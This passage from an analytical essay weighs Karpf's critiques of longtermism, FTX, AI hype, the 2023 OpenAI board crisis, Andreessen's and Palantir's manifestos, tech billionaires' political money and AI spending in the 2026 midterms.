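He also finds it arrogant to think that we live at the turning point of history. He suspects that ours is one turning point among many, and that our choices matter about as much as our ancestors' did. MacAskill raised similar doubts in a 2019 essay, "Are We Living at the Most Influential Time in History?", so longtermists don't have to believe that our time is uniquely important. They do need some reason to think that what we do now will still matter in a thousand years, and the risk of extinction is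 the obvious one.

### Made-up probabilities

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, attacks longtermism along with Mars colonies and the conquest of death in his book *More Everything Forever*. Karpf praised the book almost without reservation in *Book Review* (May 2025). He particularly liked the chapter on longtermists and rationalists, who he says dress up "toy reasoning" with completely made-up probabilities.

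Becker objects to an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. If 10^52 people might one day exist, then an action that raises the chance of their existing by more than 10^−43 is worth more than saving a billion lives today. Nobody can tell a probability of 10^−43 from zero, or from 10^−60, so the result depends on which number someone chooses. Becker contrasts this with the overwhelming evidence that people alive now need help.

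The objection to that calculation seems right, but worrying about AI doesn't depend on it. Toby Ord, one of the philosophers Becker discusses, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century was about one in ten. His estimate is a judgment that can't be checked against past extinctions, but governments have to make such judgments about anything that has never happened. Karpf made one himself in 2023 when he called existential risk "low probability". If he meant one in a thousand, the expected loss among the eight billion people alive today would be eight million lives, which is a reason to take precautions even if we give no weight to future people.

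Karpf also reviewed *On the Edge*, Nate Silver's book about gamblers, venture capitalists and effective altruists, for *Foreign Policy*. He announced the review in *The Future, Now and Then* in September 2024, under the heading "What Nate Silver gets wrong about risk". One of Silver's main characters is Sam Bankman-Fried, who took expected value more literally than almost anyone.

### Billionaires and FTX

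In his 2022 essay, Karpf said that the world's richest men fund longtermism and that it makes their business decisions feel historically important. By that reasoning, if Elon Musk is carrying consciousness to the stars, the treatment of Tesla's workers seems minor, and a government that regulates his rockets wrongs trillions of future people. Karpf said Musk and the investor Peter Thiel were using longtermists as "intellectual cover".

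The essay doesn't mention Bankman-Fried, the billionaire who did the most damage to effective altruism. Mounk recounts in *The Problem with Effective Altruism* that Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, saying he would give away 99% of what he earned, but that it collapsed in November 2022 and he turned out to have misappropriated much of his customers' money. Quartz estimated his fortune at $26 billion in spring 2022 and $991 million by mid-November. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

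Karpf warned about billionaires three months before FTX collapsed, and his Becker review mentions Bankman-Fried only in a list of billionaires who support the thinkers Becker discusses and get support from them. Still, the collapse bears out his general worry. MacAskill condemned the fraud, and Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) quotes him as saying he was ashamed if goodwill toward his ideas had "laundered fraud".

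Effective altruists reply that one donor's fraud doesn't refute the ideas. Mosquito nets prevent malaria whoever pays for them, and FTX's collapse didn't make the argument about future people any better or worse. In *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, Richard Chappell (2022) singled out a passage in Matthews's Vox article as the most right. It says that longtermism, billionaires' money and getting rich in order to give weren't the problem. Matthews blamed an immature culture instead.

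This reply is correct about the ideas. Whether they helped cause the fraud depends partly on whether Bankman-Fried believed them. According to Daily Nous, he told an interviewer that effective altruism was "mostly a front". If it was, he didn't steal because of these ideas, but he did use them as cover, as Karpf feared.

If Bankman-Fried was sincere, the ideas look worse. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would take it, with some caveats, and seemed willing to keep taking it. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22% but leave about a 0.1% chance that the world still exists. Most effective altruists would refuse, but they need a principle for when to stop relying on expected value.

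### Are extinction warnings a form of hype?

Karpf borrows the word "critihype" from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, to describe critics who believe everything a technology's promoters say and then worry about it. In AI these critics are sometimes called "doomers" and the promoters "boomers". The doomers expect superhuman machines to bring disaster and the boomers expect abundance, but both think the machines are coming soon. Karpf disagreed, writing in 2022 that there was a very strong case that we were nowhere near artificial general intelligence and might never get there. He preferred critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who study the bias and errors of systems already in use, like policing software trained on the records of racist policing.

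He also thinks the industry benefits when people talk about the future. He told Hendrix in 2022 that technology leaders had become tired of being blamed for the present. In October 2024 he wrote that stories about coming breakthroughs keep regulators and ordinary people from getting involved. He has called OpenAI a "cash furnace" that has to feel like the future, because its investors are guessing what other investors will want rather than judging the engineering.

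A warning that a product might end the world can serve this purpose almost as well as a promise, because it implies that the product is powerful. Sam Altman signed a one-sentence public statement about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, while OpenAI was selling ChatGPT.

But a claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. The possible gain is a reason to check whether people without it say the same thing, and many do. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google that same month to speak more freely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with him, is a professor. Companies can also gain from the opposite message. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems, a view close to Karpf's own.

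Governments can address both kinds of risk. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered discrimination and privacy as well as safety tests for the most powerful models. Karpf had proposed a similar mixture that month in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, which called for guardrails to protect copyright and patients' privacy and to evaluate existential risk concerns. So he accepts that someone should evaluate the existential risk, and his dispute with moderate doomers is mostly about how likely it is and how much attention it deserves.

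In 2022, Karpf wrote that winning at chess or producing convincing text had no relationship to building general machine intelligence. That view has held up poorly. The successors of those text generators now write and run software and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. This doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it makes it much harder to dismiss machines with broad abilities as a distant prospect.

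Some of the companies' warnings come with requests for regulation. In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in the *New York Times* for a federal transparency standard that would make developers of the most powerful models publish how they test for serious risks and reduce them. That October David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he meant that big companies write rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That does happen, and Amodei may well expect Anthropic to do better than its rivals under his rules. But a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for a federal law, and whether the rules are good depends on what they require.

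### The OpenAI board, November 2023

OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, so its board could put safety ahead of investors. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, suggesting that he had been less than candid with the directors, as Columbia Journalism Review recounts. Microsoft, a major investor, said it would hire him and his colleague Greg Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them. Within five days Altman was back, with a mostly new board.

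Many people blamed effective altruism for Sam Altman's firing. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* notes that two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the movement. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* reports that a foundation devoted to effective altruism gave OpenAI at least $30 million in its early years and had an executive on the board. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI* describes two factions inside the company. One saw ChatGPT's success as a reason to launch more products, and the other, which feared existential risk, saw it as a reason to slow down.

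That can't be the whole explanation, because Toner and McCauley needed two more votes. They got them from Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, treats the dismissal as a fight over who controlled the company. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. After a law firm's review in 2024, OpenAI said that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, though by then Altman was in charge again.

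A commenter on *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, citing *Wall Street Journal* reporting, points out that about two days before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever saw executives discussing Toner on an internal channel and saying that the real problem was effective altruism and that OpenAI needed to cut its ties to the movement. If this helped turn Sutskever against Altman, the effort to get rid of effective altruists was one cause of the crisis.

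Whatever their motives, the directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they could not keep him out. Microsoft had the money and the computers, and the employees were ready to leave with him. Many of them were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

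## Why does he think tech billionaires have too much say over AI?

A month before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Marc Andreessen published a long argument for letting technology companies proceed without interference. Andreessen co-founded Netscape, whose browser brought many people onto the web in the 1990s, and later Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capital firms.

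In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that economic growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries' populations are falling and resources are limited, he thinks only technology can keep raising living standards. He believes more technology can solve any material problem, and gives vaccines for pandemics and electric light for darkness as examples. He thinks free markets are the best way to get that technology because prices carry information that no central planner could collect.

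Marc Andreessen also answers people who resent tech fortunes, citing the economist William Nordhaus to argue that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. He writes that any slowdown of AI will cost lives, and he calls preventing an AI that could have saved people "a form of murder".

Near the end of his manifesto, Marc Andreessen lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas rather than bad people. They include monopolies and corruption, but also existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, and "trust and safety", the industry's name for work on fraud and abuse. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) suggests he would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped sooner.

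### Thirty years of optimists

Andreessen presents optimism as a challenge to the people in charge. Karpf answers in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* that optimists have been in charge for his whole adult life. Magazines put them on covers, and governments cut their taxes and stopped regulating their monopolies. Karpf wants to judge them by their record. In the 1990s they promised that technology would fix the environment and that economic growth would make everyone better off. Since then, climate change has worsened and the wealth gap has grown to its widest since the 1920s.

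Karpf recognized the ideas in Andreessen's manifesto from reading *Wired*. Louis Rossetto, who co-founded the magazine, used to say that only pessimism and fear stood in the way of progress, and he was still calling for "militant optimism" in 2018. Karpf judges the 1990s version less harshly because the Cold War had just ended and the commercial internet was too new to have produced results. Andreessen more or less acknowledges the connection by naming Rossetto, Kevin Kelly and Stewart Brand, all prominent in the early magazine, among techno-optimism's "patron saints."

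Karpf's best argument is that people can influence the direction of technology as well as its speed. Andreessen writes as if society could only speed it up or slow it down. How AI develops will depend on whether the biggest profits are in military uses or laboratory science, and on whether government agencies have to check systems for biased data before using them. This makes Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is a form of murder much weaker, since a rule that slows one use of AI may not affect medical research. But some rules will delay treatments, and Karpf doesn't say how he would weigh the people who die waiting against the harms the rules prevent.

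He adds that government as well as markets built Silicon Valley. Space-race spending paid for much of its early growth, venture capital grew out of changes to tax policy in the 1970s, and Tesla needed California's emissions trading scheme. If Andreessen wants faster progress, Karpf says, he should support taxing billionaires and quintupling the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research.

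A defender of Andreessen could accept this history but dispute what it proves. Reason's *How Venture Capital Made the Future*, a review of a book by Sebastian Mallaby, attributes Silicon Valley's lead over Boston and Japan to its many small firms, which competed fiercely but could also work together. Boston also had plenty of defense money, so public funding can't explain the difference.

Karpf also says little about the benefits of technology. He grants some recent progress in clean energy but never discusses the Nordhaus figure, which is the best evidence in the manifesto. He jokes instead, asking whether Andreessen is seven years old and diagnosing a midlife crisis. His more serious jibe is about Andreessen's paraphrase of the 1909 Futurist Manifesto by Filippo Marinetti, who later helped write the Fascist Manifesto. Karpf takes this as a sign of which allies Andreessen welcomes. But the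 manifesto's list of patron saints also includes Andy Warhol and Brad DeLong, an economist who served under President Clinton, so the list is weak evidence of anyone's politics.

Even if Nordhaus is right and tech fortunes are a small share of the benefits of technology, as Andreessen says, they could still give their owners a dangerous amount of political power. If a technology creates $10 trillion of value and its creators keep 2%, a handful of people may have $200 billion to spend on politics, while the other $9.8 trillion is spread over millions of people who each gain a little.

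### Where the money comes from

Karpf wrote about that danger in "The Gravitational Force of Tech Money" in March 2024. He says in the subtitle that the main story since the public turned against the big platforms has been "too few people with too much capital". In a passage that Interfluidity quotes, he distinguishes ordinary money from "tidal-force money", which is on a different scale. Ordinary people differ in whether they can afford food, housing or retirement, and well-run public programs predictably affect those things.

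A year later, in *The Three Types of Money Behind Silicon Valley's Rise to Dominance*, Karpf traced the industry's rise to government contracts, product sales and financial speculation. The mix changed over time. As space-race money tapered off, companies turned to consumers. Speculation took off in the dot-com boom, faded, and then returned during nearly twenty years of very low interest rates.

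Karpf thinks a healthy industry needs some of each. Without speculation, few new companies could start, and without government money there would be far too little basic research. But he complains that speculation now far exceeds the rest. He borrows John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a beauty contest in which each judge tries to guess whom the other judges will pick.

His example is Palantir, which sells data software to the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. It had revenue of $2.87 billion, and its shares traded at about 600 times its earnings. Karpf says the price would fall roughly 600-fold if everyone tried to sell. That overstates the drop, because even a dull company might trade at 20 times its yearly earnings. A fall to that level would be 30-fold, and shareholders would still lose about 97% of their money.

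Karpf explains that rich people can still spend paper wealth by borrowing cash against their shares, which lets them avoid selling the shares and paying capital gains tax. Elon Musk spent $278 million on the 2024 election, about 0.03% of what Tesla was worth a few months later, and the Trump administration then dropped investigations into Musk's company. Karpf wrote in May 2026 that buying the government had turned out to be Musk's "cheapest option". The administration disliked that sort of regulation anyway, so it might have dropped some of the cases even if Musk had spent nothing.

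In June he published "Organized People vs Organized Money". The title echoes an old idea in community organizing, that people without money can get power through numbers. He wrote in the subtitle that extreme inequality "completely wrecks democracy and civil society". He wants Congress and regulators to tax the tech fortunes, enforce antitrust law and add a great deal of "friction" to speculation, but he is vague about the details. A tax on large loans against shares would follow from his analysis, but he doesn't propose one in the 2025 essay.

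### Palantir's manifesto

In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point manifesto, condensed from a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and a colleague. Karpf (2026) treats it as advertising in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*. He argues that Palantir wants to be the leading weapons maker of the next century, at the government's expense. Its shares were still trading at over 230 times earnings, so it also had to keep investors excited.

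Karpf thinks Palantir's manifesto was also aimed at President Trump. Two weeks earlier, Trump had praised Palantir online and included its stock ticker. The manifesto's last points describe some cultures as "regressive and harmful" and reject "a vacant and hollow pluralism", and Karpf thinks they would suit a modern Mussolini. In a companion post, *Palantir's CEO is like a James Bond villain*, he adds that manifestos like this one and Andreessen's tell job applicants what they have to believe.

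In *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Palantir says Silicon Valley owes the United States "a moral debt". Karpf also thinks that the public built Silicon Valley and should get something back, but he wants that return to come through taxes, whereas Palantir would provide weapons.

His account of Palantir's motives is plausible, but it doesn't address the argument for AI weapons, which is that hostile countries will build them regardless. He also mentions the Pentagon's standoff with Anthropic in March as a warning to contractors who don't follow the party line. That fits awkwardly with the theory that billionaires control the government, because the government was threatening a very rich company.

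### Is there such a thing as AI populism?

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, though no one was hurt. In *AI populism's warning shots*, the technology writer Jasmine Sun (2026) treated the attack as the extreme end of "AI populism", a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted", however useful the tools may be. Her milder examples included local campaigns against data centers. She also argued that AI policy no longer belongs to a few experts, because most people who now care about AI are concerned with how it affects things they already believed in.

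Karpf replied to her by name the next day in *"AI Populism" is a term that obscures more than it reveals*. He agrees that AI policy is no longer a matter only for experts, but he objects to a category that groups neighbors at a zoning hearing with a man throwing a firebomb. It also includes both Karpf and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone and whose book the firebombing suspect had apparently read. The people at the hearings are more like the Sierra Club members Karpf used to work with. Altman had blamed a critical magazine article for the firebombing, and Karpf thinks broad labels help Altman discredit all his critics at once.

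He is right about that, but he also lumps people together. He writes of "Yudkowsky fans throwing molotov cocktails" based on one suspect, and says the two groups have "practically nothing in common". Yet many people who fear extinction also ask legislators for disclosure rules, which is one of the things he praises the local activists for doing. Sun's definition also fits Karpf rather well, since he thinks billionaires are imposing AI on an unwilling public. He mainly objects to being grouped with the other people it covers. He might prefer "anti-oligarchic sentiment", the description in Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La*.

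Karpf also says OpenAI should welcome the obstacles that democracy puts in its way. An industry this large will provoke a backlash, he argues, and if people can't object through hearings, votes and unions, some of them will turn to violence. The Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, smashed machines because unions were illegal. The attack on Altman's house is a poor example, though, because a zoning hearing wouldn't have done much to ease the attacker's fear of extinction.

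### Data centers as a bank shot

In May 2026 the columnist David Wallace-Wells called data centers a distraction from the larger fight over who controls AI. Karpf, in *The Data Center Bankshot*, concedes that their energy use wouldn't make his top ten worries about AI. But he thinks fighting data centers can work like a bank shot in pool, which reaches its target by bouncing off a cushion.

In Karpf's scenario, local opposition slows construction, and AI companies can't keep up the steady run of announcements that futurity depends on. Investors then lose confidence and the bubble bursts, leaving Altman, Musk, Andreessen and other tech billionaires with less power and the public with more say over the rules. Karpf wants the crash soon because he expects a later one to be worse. For now he has given up on Washington, where he thinks the White House doesn't care and members of Congress are afraid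 of AI companies' election spending, but state and local officials might still listen.

The first step has had some success. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion stalled or were blocked in the first three months of 2026. The opposition also crosses party lines: 53% of conservative Republicans oppose having a data center nearby, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. But the companies can fight back. Fortune (2026) reports that West Virginia reduced local zoning powers over data centers in 2025, and that developers have sued a Michigan township and a North Carolina county over their decisions.

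The later steps are doubtful. Nvidia's revenue had doubled by November, so the friction hadn't yet slowed the spending much. If companies are building too many data centers, blocking some of them might even prolong the boom by keeping the companies from wasting money. And a crash wouldn't necessarily weaken the people Karpf has in mind. By his own account, technology shares crashed in 2022 and rebounded within about a year. The giants with the most cash would also be best placed to buy whatever was left after a crash.

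Local vetoes also have a drawback, because zoning boards that can stop a data center can also stop apartments. Karpf himself complains about how expensive homes have become since the 1990s. The Abundance movement wants to remove such obstacles to building, but Karpf wrote in March that he distrusts it because it is too open to letting the wealthy do as they like. That may be a fair worry about some of its supporters, but it leaves the obstacles to building apartments in place.

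### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

Karpf's claim that Congress fears AI money is easier to test now that the industry has spent heavily on an election. The industry's largest political network, Leading the Future, opposes strict AI rules. It is a group of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched with over $100 million, including $25 million checks from the founders of Andreessen's firm, according to a Politico Magazine profile excerpted in the forum post *Big Money Moves to Block AI Regulations*. Its main rival, Public First, has money from Anthropic and favors more regulation.

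The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator running in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes major AI companies disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. ArcaMax reports that the OpenAI-linked group spent more than $7.5 million on the race. Its ads attacked Bores for having the support of tech billionaires, though the group had such donors itself. One of Bores's billionaire supporters was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022.

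Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept, says the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, about two-fifths of their spending in all the primaries. Fortune (2026) puts the total at $27 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who told both companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but because both sides spent so much, his loss doesn't show that its ads changed many votes.

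The general election went badly for the industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. They had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Much of that was probably crypto money, since The Intercept found in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. But AI groups did poorly too. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

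These losses don't prove that the ads had no effect, because Democrats won control of Congress and the same candidates might have lost by more without the ads. Still, organized people did better than Karpf had feared. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) found that anger about data centers helped shape key races. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a backlash in both parties had led AI groups to change tactics even before the vote.

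The industry may have influence that election results don't show, however. Its candidates won safe seats, but White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that they were always going to win those. Money spent on these races can still buy goodwill. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* argues that politicians never quite believe a safe seat is safe, so donations and threats can influence them without deciding any election. Karpf makes a similar claim about Congress. The claim is hard to check because a bill that nobody dares to introduce leaves no record.

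*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), a July CNBC piece on Representative Ted Lieu's website, reported that the spending was meant to influence AI bills in Congress. So far there is no clear case of the spending changing a law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after Leading the Future named Bores as its first target, and the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027.
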